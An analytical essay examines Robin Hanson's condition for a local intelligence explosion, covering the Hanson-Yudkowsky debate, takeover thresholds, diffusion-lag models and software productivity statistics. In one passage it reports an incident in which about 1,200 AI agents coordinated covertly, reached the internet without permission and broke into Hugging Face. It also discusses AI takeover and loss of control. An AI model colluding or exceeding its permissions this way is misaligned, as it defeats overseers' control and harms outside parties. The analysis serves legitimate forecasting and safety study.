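# Testing conditions for an intelligence explosion with software productivity data

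## Hanson's condition and the argument behind it

An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI progress caused by recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps to build a better one. The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined such a machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humanity needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

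Good required a more capable machine than the loop needs. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that a machine needs to be good only at building AI, and could be bad at other things, such as charming people. He guesses that the threshold lies between an improved optimizing compiler and an AI equivalent of the mathematician John von Neumann that thinks faster than any human and along many lines at once.

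Whether the loop accelerates or dies out depends on what Yudkowsky calls returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further improvement a system can get by using its last improvement. He compares these returns to *k* in nuclear physics, the average number of new neutrons each neutron in a pile of uranium produces. If *k* is below one, the reaction fades. The first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, had a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled every two minutes. In a bomb, *k* might be 2.3. Similarly, an AI with weak returns would improve itself a little and stall, one with returns slightly above break-even would grow as the world economy does, and one with strong and quick returns would explode. Yudkowsky defends the last view and attributes the middle one, roughly, to the economist Robin Hanson.

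Hanson's disagreement rests on his view of software innovation. He describes computers as doing mental tasks by combining modules, which are pieces of program that each do some job. Software innovation means improving those modules, adding new ones and finding new ways to combine them. Much of this work is routine, because software is fragile and programmers have to keep writing modules that resemble old ones but work in a slightly different setting. A team that finds an improvement usually sells access to it, which pays for the next project and lets everyone else build on it.

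AI could speed up this work in two ways. In a local explosion, one project pulls far ahead of everyone else. In a general explosion, the whole industry or economy accelerates together, with AI systems everywhere contributing to one another's progress. Hanson does not dispute that a general explosion could happen; he once forecast a world economy that doubles in between a month and a year. Yudkowsky explains the difference with two comparisons. When he wrote, China was growing at about 8% a year and Australia at 3%, because China could easily import knowledge that others had already produced. Chimpanzees could not catch up with humans this way, because genetic improvements in the human line never reached the chimpanzee gene pool, and the gap kept widening.

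### From Bostrom's trajectory to the condition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the local version at length in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 6*, a set of notes for a reading group on the book, gives the equation at the centre of his account:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom draws the system's capability as a rising curve with several marks on it. The human baseline is the ability of a representative adult with the information and tools now available in developed countries. Next comes the crossover, after which the system's improvement comes mainly from its own work rather than from others'. The civilization baseline is the current combined intellectual capability of all humanity. Bostrom thinks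 the climb from human level to superintelligence will more likely take minutes, days, months or years than decades. Unless there is extensive collaboration beforehand, he expects a single project to get there alone and end up in a position to rule everything.

Hanson reviewed the book on his blog in 2014 and asked what a project would need in order to follow its curve. Because the baselines are flat, he infers that the project keeps its innovations to itself and that everyone else's tools barely improve while it advances. The project also begins with a tiny fraction of the world's resources. To get from there to world dominance in weeks, it has to become better at software innovation than "the entire rest of the world put together", which means producing more software innovation than everyone else combined (Hanson's condition).

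The argument treats capability as an accumulated stock of innovations. If a project's stock starts below the rest of the world's and ends above it, the project must have added more over that period than everyone else combined. But it need not outproduce them at first. A project with a thousandth of the world's stock could grow ten times as fast in percentage terms and still produce only a hundredth as much innovation as everyone else. A project could therefore be far into a takeover before it meets the condition.

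Hanson's condition also differs from crossover. *Superintelligence 6* includes a toy model of two projects, each starting at a tenth of the size of the world. One supplies all its own inputs, so it is at crossover from the first day, even though it would have to be ten times larger to match everyone else. The other draws mostly on the world's improvements and reaches crossover only when it has grown as large as the world. In this model, the two thresholds coincide for a project that relies on outside tools and ideas, but for a self-contained project, Hanson's condition is harder to meet than crossover.

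Hanson restated the argument in his book *The Age of Em*, and *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes the passage at length. The later version is a little broader, requiring the AI to outdo the rest of the world at some combination of innovation and theft. Yudkowsky's own scenario is broader still. An AI that solved a problem such as designing proteins to order, and used the solution to build molecular machinery, could win with that technology alone, whatever its share of the world's software. So a project might take over without meeting Hanson's 2014 condition, though it would need some other enormous advantage.

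### The premises and the replies

Hanson doubts that any small project could meet the condition, and much of the doubt comes from his view of intelligence. He takes it to be the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many tasks, and he thinks minds do those tasks with a large collection of well-honed modules. A system that innovates well across a wide range would need thousands of good modules. To innovate much better than everyone else, it would need much better versions of that many, which is more than he thinks a project on the scale of the first nuclear weapons or rockets could turn out. He compares the idea of a lone superintelligence with what someone in the year 1000 might have imagined on hearing that "industry" was coming and involved iron and coal: a blacksmith who forges himself an industry and waves it about in the town square. Real industry sat in thousands of places and took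 thousands of inventions. (The comparison is less comforting at a larger scale. No blacksmith conquered the world with industry, but a handful of industrial countries came to rule a good part of it.)

Yudkowsky responds by comparing humans with chimpanzees. The two species share the vast majority of their neural architecture, and human brains are only about four times as large, yet humans and chimpanzees differ enormously in what they can do. Natural selection produced that difference through random mutation, without foresight. He also argues that because the human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, brains should have shrunk if better brain algorithms had run into sharply diminishing returns, since a smaller brain could have done the same work with less energy. Brains grew instead, so at least some of the improvements must have made further investment in the brain more worthwhile,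 and a self-improving AI would need improvements that do the same. He allows that the returns may have levelled off in very recent human evolution.

Hanson draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same animals. He says humans won mainly through culture, because a modest difference in brains took them past the threshold where they could copy and accumulate one another's discoveries. Yudkowsky grants some of this, since nobody can cross the same threshold twice. But he suggests that humans may be only 1% of the way past it, because people cannot copy a skill directly from one head to another, as AI systems might. In *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, a transcript of a later debate, Hanson still calls culture "humanity's superpower" and says that the spread of innovations typically matters more than their invention. His opponent answered that an innovation would spread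 inside one giant AI in under a millisecond. It is hard to learn much more from a single case in which brains, language and population all changed together, and Yudkowsky concedes that it yields few quantities.

Another premise is that the rest of the world is already innovating as well as it can and looking for abstractions that make innovation easier, so a small project is unlikely to know something that everyone else has missed. In a 2008 debate, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson imagined a company called UberTool. It would develop a set of tools that help to improve one another, keep the main gains to itself, and expand suddenly when it could dominate most industries. The closest real example was the team of Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a rapidly self-improving set of tools. In 1968 the team showed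 a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s it had lost most of its funding, and it dispersed. Hanson concluded that tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thinks Engelbart's loop was too weak to count. He proposed a factor called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thinks the whole human economy has low recursivity, because people have reinvested the gains from farming, science and computers in everything except their own brains. *Superintelligence 6* gives a rough calculation of how weak an ordinary loop can be. Suppose Google makes web searches 10% faster, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. Google then saves 0.05% of its work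 time, and makes its next improvement 1.0005 times as fast. The loop would be much stronger if the tool did most of the staff's thinking.

Strong feedback alone is not enough for the local scenario. Hanson argues that if better software makes it easier to write more software, and this holds nearly as well outside the project as inside, the project gains little on the world. Whether he is right depends on the shape of the growth curve. Let $S$ be a stock of innovations that feeds its own increase. If $dS/dt = kS$, with the same $k$ for everyone, all stocks grow at the same percentage rate, shares never change, and Hanson's premise holds exactly. If instead $dS/dt = kS^{1+a}$, with $a$ above zero, larger stocks grow at a faster percentage rate and a small lead keeps widening. Yudkowsky has something like this in mind when he describes a seven-day lead over a rival turning into a technological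 gulf. His extreme example is a trick that delivers superintelligence five seconds after its discovery, which no rival would happen to find in the same five seconds. He does not believe such a trick exists, but uses it to show that high enough returns outweigh everything else.

Accelerating growth favours the largest stock of innovations, so a small project is at a disadvantage as long as outsiders pool their innovations into a larger stock. One project can outgrow the rest only if its own feedback is stronger, or if everyone else is split into closed groups that are each smaller than it is.

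The obvious way for the project to stop outsiders from using its gains is to keep them secret, but Hanson says this means giving up revenue. Yudkowsky illustrates the same trade-off with Stephen King, who does far better by selling a novel to hundreds of thousands of readers than by keeping it to himself. But Yudkowsky thinks a project would have no reason to sell a discovery that was powerful enough and that it could exploit quickly. He also expected the project to lose little through secrecy, because AI systems in 2008 were so different that an improvement to one was of no use to another.

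Events have favored Hanson on that last point. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 scorecard of the debate, notes that AI has converged on neural networks and largely on one design, the transformer, so a better transformer helps with speech, language and images alike. Commenters on the piece disagreed, arguing that developers still train most large models from scratch and reuse little of what earlier ones learned. The choice between secrecy and revenue has also turned out to be less strict than either man assumed, because an AI company can sell a model's answers while keeping the model and the methods behind it secret.

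Hanson argues that most software progress really comes from hardware, because good ideas usually exist already but can't be used until machines are cheap enough to run them. Yudkowsky disagreed. He noted that chess algorithms had recently improved much faster than the hardware they ran on, and in the 2008 debate he thought a desktop computer of the time, or perhaps even one from 1996, could probably run a mind about as smart as a human's. His view has held up poorly. The scorecard attributes the success of AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, chiefly to its running on graphics processors, and reports that the computing power used for machine-learning runs then doubled about every six months until 2020. The implications for Hanson's condition are less clear, because dependence on hardware puts a small team in a basement at a disadvantage but could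 favour a project rich enough to buy a large share of the world's chips.

That leaves architecture, the overall design of an AI system. In nine years as an AI researcher, Hanson never saw a choice of architecture make a huge difference relative to other reasonable ones. In *The Age of Em*, he says a local explosion requires a very powerful, undiscovered design that one team finds first and keeps secret for long enough. He likens this to "a super-villain comic book plot", and it fits poorly with his wider view, recorded in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, that most innovation is lots of little things. Yudkowsky thinks much better designs than the human brain almost certainly exist, because a blind search found the brain and psychologists keep finding how badly it handles simple problems. He adds that people have tried only some combinations of cleverness and brute-force search.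 He thinks the chance that the next new combination sets off an explosion is much less than half, but the chance that some combination eventually does is a good deal higher.

Yudkowsky and Hanson also argued about programs that play the board game Go. When Yudkowsky took early progress in Go as confirming his predictions, Hanson replied in *How Different AGI Software* that a small, secretive team can often innovate well in one product, and that a single innovation can matter a lot, but that big lumps of innovation are rare. In 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, produced AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without studying any human games. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky stressed that Go programs had gone in two years from posing no real threat to professionals to being far better than all of them, thanks to a better and simpler architecture and without any self-improvement.

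Go is one game, so later general-purpose models bear more directly on the premise about modules. Yudkowsky has claimed GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as evidence for his side, because a simple network handled many kinds of task where he says Hanson expected each to need its own training. The scorecard found no unambiguous prediction of this in the text of the debate. Still, the development itself counts against part of Hanson's premise. Hanson wrote that there is "no one place to improve" intelligence, but the training process now looks a lot like such a place. A single training process gives a single network some skill at translation, programming and answering medical questions, and a better process tends to raise many of those skills together. Engineers don't have to build whatever modules form inside the network one by one.

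His inference about small projects has held up better. These models get their breadth from a large part of everything people have written, and from computing power that no small team could afford. Their improvements also look like the many small gains Hanson expected. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in a hundred little ways. I think he could fairly say that a tiny project taking over the world remains as implausible as he found it.

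But the leading projects are now large companies, and such a company would only have to beat the world at improving the training process and the software around it, rather than at thousands of separate skills.

Several of the disputed quantities can be measured today, although Yudkowsky is wary of extrapolating from economic history to a process without precedent. Statistics on software productivity provide evidence on whether better software already makes the next round of software cheaper to produce. Figures on the concentration of research help indicate how far any one organisation is from matching the combined effort of all the others. Records of how quickly programming tools and AI models reach competitors help indicate how long a lead lasts.

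## Turning the condition into quantities that can be measured

Hanson put his condition in words, so it needs units before anyone can check it against data. Let $s$ be a project's share of the world's research input, which is the labour, human or AI, and the computing power that go into finding improvements. Let $p$ be its relative research productivity, meaning the innovation it gets from a unit of input divided by the average elsewhere. If everyone else gets one unit of innovation per unit of input, the rest of the world produces $1-s$ and the project produces $sp$. The project therefore out-innovates everyone else combined when

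$$p > \frac{1-s}{s}$$

This inequality is the report's own arithmetic; Hanson gives no formula.

| Share of world research input | Relative productivity must exceed | Share of world innovation if $p = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 3% |
| 10% | 9 | 25% |
| 25% | 3 | 50% |
| 50% | 1 | 75% |

A project with 1% of the world's research has to be about a hundred times as productive as the average, the kind of case Hanson did not find credible. With a quarter of the world's research, it has to be only a little over three times as productive. The required productivity falls so quickly as a project's share grows that hiring researchers and buying chips could help a project more than a brilliant idea would.

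The result depends on counting AI labour consistently. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider AI systems that match experts at AI research and cost about as much to run as today's. They estimate that one leading developer's computing power could then sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Leading companies employ thousands. An analyst who counted only human staff would see that developer's $p$ rise about a thousandfold, while one who counted AI workers as input would mostly see $s$ rise. Both would reach the same conclusion if each applied the same counting method to rivals. If the rivals ran similar systems on similar amounts of computing power, the developer's advantage would disappear.

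Relative productivity also changes with a group's size. Yudkowsky writes that a ten-person startup often seems about as innovative as a corporation of ten thousand. If this were literally true, the startup would produce a thousand times as much innovation per person, enough for a group with 0.1% of the world's researchers to outdo the rest. But he thinks human research scales very badly with headcount. If so, the startup would lose most of its advantage as it hired.

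He expects AI to scale better because it can copy skills directly. His example of the human problem is a 1999 chess game in which more than 50,000 people took part over the internet against Garry Kasparov, choosing their moves by vote. They played far better than their best individual players could have, and still lost. (Kasparov was apparently reading their forum during the game, which Yudkowsky admits weakens the example.)

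Innovation needs a unit, since a plain count of discoveries would give a bug fix the same weight as the transformer. One option is to measure the savings that innovations produce. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) measures research capability by how far the cost of completing a fixed set of tasks has fallen. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) looks at the computing power needed to train a model to a given level. On one version of this measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Because such savings multiply, they are easier to add up as doublings. A 700-fold gain is about nine and a half doublings, or 1.35 a year.

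### Leakage and the size of a lead

Out-innovating everyone for a year is worth much less if they have all the results by the next. Suppose a project adds $A$ units of innovation a year, and each one reaches its rivals after a diffusion lag of $L$ years. At any moment the rivals lack only what the project found in the last $L$ years, so

$$\text{lead} = A \times L$$

A project that makes 12 innovations a year with a six-month lag is six ahead. Ten years later it has made 120 more and is still six ahead. If it doubles its output, the lead climbs to 12 over the next six months and stops there. The lead keeps widening only if the rate of innovation $A$ or the lag $L$ keeps growing.

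A similar model in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (Nelson and Phelps, 1966) assumes that firms use the best technology that was available some years earlier, with a shorter delay where managers are better educated. If the delay is constant, firms' technology improves as fast as the best available technology and stays the same proportion behind it.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models AI progress with a follower that does some research of its own and also closes a fixed fraction of its gap to the leader each month by copying. If both speeds are constant, the gap settles at the difference between the leader's speed and the speed of the follower's own research, divided by that fraction. So $A \times L$ overstates the lead over rivals that make progress through their own research.

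Hanson's point about shared feedback also follows from the formula. Suppose the rest of the world makes $B$ innovations a year, and these take the same time $L$ to reach the project. The project then has $A \times L$ innovations that the world lacks, and the world has $B \times L$ that the project lacks. The project is ahead on balance only if $A$ is larger than $B$, which is Hanson's condition. If better software raises $A$ and $B$ by the same percentage, it doesn't change which is larger.

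A project that reads everything the day it appears and publishes nothing is ahead of the world, whatever its size. But with 1% of world research, average productivity and a one-year lag, it is ahead by only 1% of a year's innovation, or about four days of the world's progress. Even perfect secrecy, which makes $L$ unlimited, would only let that lead accumulate at the rate of the project's own work. For its private discoveries to outgrow everything the world has published, the project would have to innovate faster than the world at some point.

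A constant lag is less reassuring when progress speeds up. At 1.35 doublings a year, a leader six months ahead has software about 1.6 times as efficient as its nearest rival's. If both progressed ten times as fast and the lag stayed at six months, the leader's software would be about a hundred times as efficient. $A$ would have grown tenfold with $L$ unchanged, even if the leader had gained no additional share of world innovation.

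*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* considers whether the lag would stay at six months. It corrects its author's earlier argument that a lead of between a few months and three years could let one project take over the world, even if AI progress was spread among many projects. The author came to think they had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but they stay three seconds apart. If the front car gets 90% of its acceleration from a wind that pushes both cars, its lead in seconds shrinks greatly. Similarly, if everyone innovates ten times as fast, a project needs ten times as many hoarded ideas to stay a year ahead.

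That argument works best for ideas that rivals rediscover, because faster research brings the rediscovery forward. Copying depends on things like spies, hackers and staff who change jobs. A commenter on the review suggested that these might speed up much less than research does, and the author agreed that this would matter but wasn't sure it would matter enough. So the lag should shrink for rediscovered ideas but might barely change for copied ones, and nobody has much basis yet for saying which kind will dominate.

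A rival six months behind could also take longer than six months to catch up if the leader stopped. In Gan's example it takes a year, because about 81% of the rival's initial progress comes from copying, and there is less left to copy as the gap closes. Gan takes the six months and the year from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the 81% follows from those assumptions, so none of these figures was measured.

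### The four parts of the condition

The inequality covers only one part of the scenario Hanson was arguing about, in which a project starts small and, by improving itself, quickly comes to produce more than the rest of the world combined.

Starting small means having a low initial $s$. Hanson spoke of a tiny fraction of the world's resources but didn't set a threshold. The choice of threshold matters a lot, because a company that already does 40% of the world's research only needs $p$ above 1.5, which it might achieve in one good year.

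The requirement to exceed everyone else combined sets the threshold at half, which is a real tipping point if growth accelerates with size and nobody copies anybody. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies this reasoning to national economies. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so it couldn't outgrow the rest on its own. The other three quarters could trade among themselves and grow faster. With more than half, it could stop trading with them and still outgrow them. The paper treats copying as the most serious objection, since a leader has to discover each technology while the others can take it. It concludes that a leading country would probably need a large, well-coordinated effort to prevent copying.

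The definition has to include speed, because a firm that took forty years to dominate software research would be an ordinary monopolist. Yudkowsky, as quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, meant a timescale of "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, now think a transition in minutes, hours or days is very unlikely. Training a new leading model takes about three months, though developers can improve an existing model much faster. Feedback loops that run through hardware are slower still, because producing a large stock of better chips takes many months and building new factories takes years. On those figures, a fast explosion would take months, which would give statisticians a few data points.

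Finally, the project's AI has to be the cause of the rise. Cunningham and colleagues note that people use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from a technology that contributes to its own development to one that has fully automated it. They prefer to ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if human labour, training compute and other outside inputs were held fixed. Davidson and colleagues add that automating research would speed up progress at first, but progress could slow again if the feedback loop were weak. A company whose AI tripled its pace of progress once and never raised it again would have had a large gain but no explosion. Distinguishing a one-time gain from an explosion therefore requires observing several rounds of improvement.

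### Thresholds that are easy to confuse with it

A self-contained project can pass the crossover while it is still tiny, as in the toy model of two projects. Conversely, a giant company whose human staff do most of the world's research could meet the inequality without coming near the crossover.

Returns to software research above 1 ($r > 1$) mean, roughly, that a fully automated research process would speed itself up. This could be true in every laboratory in the world without any of them being ahead. If $r$ is below 1, a company's research would not speed itself up, but the company could still out-innovate everyone else by owning most of the world's research.

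Doubling its pace of innovation would move a company only a little closer to Hanson's condition. If the company holds 10% of research input and goes from average productivity to twice the average, its share of world innovation rises from 10% to about 18%. The doubling might also come from buying more chips rather than from higher productivity. Burtsev argues that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplifying improvement, since a self-amplifying loop may at first grow too slowly for anyone to notice.

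A project has what Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage" when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". It might gain this advantage without producing most innovation. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* gives a guess that it would probably be enough for one corporation to be doing 30% of strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. The research that matters for power is narrower than software innovation as a whole, and a project could lead in it with a modest share of the total.

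A majority of software innovation might also not be enough. Forethought considers a company that has a monopoly on frontier AI and wants to outgrow the world economy. The company would need more than half of the world's physical capital, which is worth about $400 trillion. If it started with $1 trillion of factories and robots, they would have to double every month for nine months. Forethought calls this scenario plausible but unlikely.

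### Hard cases

A company that buys 60% of the world's research and uses no AI meets the inequality whenever $p$ is above two thirds, which is possible even if its staff are somewhat worse than average. Research would then be concentrated in one company without any intelligence explosion. Measuring a majority would therefore prove little without data on how the company got it.

If a developer sells a powerful research AI to everyone at once and it helps all buyers equally, world innovation rises but no project's $p$ changes. Hanson's condition is then no closer to being met, however large the gain. This changes if the developer keeps a better version for itself, because its customers are then always using an older one. The relevant lag is the time between when the developer's own staff start using a model and when outsiders get something as good.

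Suppose ten rivals secretly make the same discovery while the leading project makes five different ones. If "combined" means a sum, the rivals lead by ten to five. If it means a union, which counts each distinct discovery once, the project leads by five to one. The union fits Hanson's argument better, because the argument concerns what the rest of the world can do, and making the same discovery ten times adds no more to that than making it once.

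This choice can decide the result. Suppose a project has 10% of research input and duplicates nothing, while nine tenths of the work elsewhere repeats somebody else's. The project then produces ten distinct results for every nine from everyone else, even if its researchers are no cleverer. Yudkowsky thinks human research contains a great deal of duplicated effort, partly because people have to explain ideas to each other in words and spend years learning what others already know. Spending and employment figures include every repeated effort, so they tend to overstate what the rest of the world achieves. The union also overstates what rivals have to work with if they never talk to one another, because none of them can use all the pooled knowledge.

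Burtsev shows mathematically that the whole industry could go through an intelligence explosion with no laboratory in the lead, even if no laboratory could sustain one alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each unit of improvement at either of two laboratories leads to another 0.6 units there in the next round and 0.5 at the other laboratory. Without sharing, each laboratory's gains shrink from 1 to 0.6 to 0.36. With sharing, each unit leads to 1.1 units in the next round, so the gains grow. Ten equal companies could go through this together while each still produced 10% of world innovation. Hanson's condition is therefore a test for a local explosion, and failing it is not evidence for or against a general one.

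Thousands of copies of one model work for different customers, and together they might do most of the world's research. Whether that counts as one project depends on who can use the results and keep them from others. The innovation belongs to the customers if each owns what its copies find, but if the developer collects all the results, it may have met the condition without anyone noticing.

The copies could also start working together. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 internal agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This fell far short of pooling the world's research, but if copies at thousands of firms acted as one group, a single project could gain a majority share of that research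 in an afternoon without making any new discoveries.

Human alliances also make it hard to define where a project ends. Forethought imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. Any 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, and then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25. For measurement, it seems best to count organisations as one project only when they share their results with each other and withhold them from everyone else.

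### Risks that remain if nobody meets the condition

If no project ever out-innovates the rest of the world, a small team's AI is much less likely to overtake everyone before they can react, but many other frightening scenarios remain possible. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion by its pace, whether or not anyone leads it, and most of their main worries follow from that pace. For example, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but viruses spread by themselves, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to patients one at a time. As AI systems take over research, people could also lose the skill and the opportunity to notice faults in them, and ten developers could each lose control of their systems this way.

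Power could still become dangerously concentrated. Chan and colleagues warn that a state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists challenges that include takeover by whoever controls superintelligence, takeover by AI itself, new weapons, and unsettled questions such as the rights of digital beings. Davidson and colleagues expect an explosion in software alone to concentrate power most, because it would depend on whoever already owned the chips and algorithms. An explosion that also needed new chip factories would spread power among many companies and countries.

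Close competition is also dangerous because it leaves the leader less room to slow down. When Gan gives the follower as much computing power as the leader, the follower catches up with a halted leader in 4.4 months instead of 12, even though it starts just as far behind.

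## What software productivity statistics measure

Relative research productivity compares how much two groups get out of their work, so official productivity statistics are a natural place to look for it. Economists define productivity as output divided by input. Labour productivity, or output per hour, counts only hours of work as input. If a company buys its programmers an AI model that writes half their code, output per hour rises even if the programmers are no better. Total factor productivity (TFP) divides output by a weighted mix of labour, capital and sometimes materials, so it doesn't count output gained by adding machines as greater efficiency. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2010), a survey of research on business productivity, describes TFP as partly "a measure of our ignorance", because it is whatever output the measured inputs fail to explain. It therefore includes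 errors in measuring inputs as well as the effects of real inventions.

Both measures need a count of output, and software has no obvious unit. Lines of code are easy to count, but by that measure a programmer who replaces 1,000 clumsy lines with 200 good ones has an output of minus 800 lines. Function points, which Allan Albrecht of IBM introduced in 1979, count what a program does for its users: its inputs, outputs, queries, files and connections to other programs, weighted by complexity. They allow comparisons between programs written in different languages. But a training method that halves the cost of building an AI model adds no function points if the model's users see the same product. Statistical agencies instead divide spending on software by a price index.

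### From spending to output

Suppose sales of an accounting program rise 10% in a year when its price, for the same quality, falls 10%. Real output then grows by about 22% (1.10/0.90 = 1.22). More than half of that growth comes from the price index, so measured output depends heavily on the index's accuracy.

Packaged software, which a company sells ready-made to many customers, has market prices. Statisticians can follow the price of the same product over time and treat a better version at the old price as a price cut. *Seasonality and Prepackaged Software Price Indexes* did this with sales data from shop scanners and found that quality-adjusted prices fell 16.8% a year from 1997 to 2003, or by about two thirds in all.

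In-house software has no price because the company that writes it never sells it. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the national accounts, estimates its value from the cost of producing it, which is mostly programmers' pay. Traditionally, BEA then deflated that value with an index of the same costs. Custom software, which a company orders from an outside developer, does have a price, but each job is different, so nobody can track one price from year to year. To deflate spending on custom software, BEA has used a blend of packaged-software prices and production costs. In the National Academies' symposium report *Software, Growth, and the Future of the U.S. Economy* (2006), Alan White, a consultant whose work on software prices was funded mostly by Microsoft, said that price estimates were better for packaged software than for custom or in-house software.

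An index built purely from wages does force measured productivity growth to zero. If programmers work $L$ hours at a wage $w$, the company spends $wL$. Dividing by a price index that follows $w$ leaves $L$ as real output, so

$$\text{output per hour} = \frac{wL/w}{L} = 1$$

in every year. Programmers could become ten times as productive without changing the result. A statistician can correct for this by assuming that productivity grows by some percentage and lowering the index to match, but measured growth will then equal the assumption.

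Blending packaged software prices into a wage-based price index doesn't fully solve the problem either. If wages rise 4%, packaged software prices fall 4%, and wages have three quarters of the weight, the index rises 2%. Spending per hour rises 4%, so measured productivity grows about 2%, regardless of whether programmers produced more per hour.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) now adjusts for productivity, so its figures avoid the extreme case. In its *Price Index for Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products*, the in-house software index fell from 109.5 in 1985 to 108.8 in 1993, with 2017 set at 100. American wages rose considerably over those years, so the nearly flat index means BEA credited in-house programmers with some productivity improvement. However, that improvement comes from BEA's method rather than from observations of programmers' work.

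The choice of price index can greatly change measured productivity growth. Between 1987 and 1990, BEA's in-house index rose about 1%, while the price index for software publishers in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' (BLS) *Sectoral Output Price Deflator for Information* fell 35%. In the BLS series *Labor Productivity for Information*, publishers' output per hour grew by 62.8%, 38.9% and 26.6% in those three years, nearly tripling. With BEA's in-house index, the same sales and hours would have given a rise of only about 83%.

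Hanson's condition is hard to test with these statistics. The software that matters most to an AI developer's progress is the code and methods it uses to train its next model, which it does not sell. BLS excludes this software because it counts only products for sale outside the industry, and BEA's figures for in-house software depend heavily on assumptions about productivity.

### The latest figures

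Output per hour at American software publishers rose 12.9% in 2025, the largest gain among the 30 service industries in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2026). It grew by an average of 4.4% a year from 2019 to 2025 and 9.7% a year from 1987 to 2025.

The 2025 jump in publishers' productivity came mainly from a change in hours worked, which fell 0.7% after years of rapid growth (the average since 2019, including 2025, was 5.9% a year). Output grew 12.1%, not much faster than its 10.6% average since 2019. AI tools may have let publishers stop hiring, but publishers may also have been cutting back after heavy hiring during the pandemic. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* makes this point about the whole economy: when firms shed hours they no longer need after a disruption, output per hour rises without any new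 technology. Main-line freight and passenger railways had the second-largest productivity gain in 2025, at 11.3%, after cutting their hours by 8%.

Large revisions are another reason to treat these figures with caution. In June 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics put software publishers' productivity growth in 2023 at 0.5%, but by the end of August it had revised the figure to 6.9%. The estimate for 2025 uses preliminary survey data and could be revised as much. The long-run average also depends heavily on 1988 to 1990, and leaving out those years lowers it from 9.7% to roughly 7% a year.

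Even perfect figures for the industry would leave $p$ unknown, because an industry average doesn't show how far any one publisher is ahead of the others.

### How far the best stand above the average

Economists have good data on productivity gaps between factories. Syverson found that, in the average American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of total factor productivity (TFP) makes 1.92 times as much as a plant at the 10th percentile with the same measured inputs. He cites work by Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow that found ratios above 5 in China and India. Newer figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *A Joint Project* show that, in the average industry in 2021, a plant at the 75th percentile produced about 2.6 times as much per hour as one at the 25th, up from 2.3 times in 1987. The TFP ratio was about 1.7, so part of the gap in output per hour comes from differences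 in equipment and materials.

Syverson reports that a plant typically keeps 60% to 80% of its productivity advantage from one year to the next. At 70%, about a sixth of the advantage would be left after five years.

The Census Bureau's experimental *Dispersion Statistics on Productivity (DiSP)* covers productivity gaps in manufacturing and retail but not software. Most studies of these gaps also measure output by revenue, adjusted for industry-wide price changes, so a firm that can charge high prices because it has few competitors looks efficient. Revenue can also understate efficiency, since efficient producers often charge less. Revenue per researcher would be an especially poor guide to innovation at an AI company, because its sales depend on how many chips it can devote to customers.

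People often claim that the best programmers are ten times as productive as the rest. The most famous source for this claim is an experiment that Harold Sackman and two colleagues published in 1968. Twelve experienced programmers worked on two problems. On one of them, the slowest needed 170 hours of debugging and the fastest needed six, a ratio of 28 to 1.

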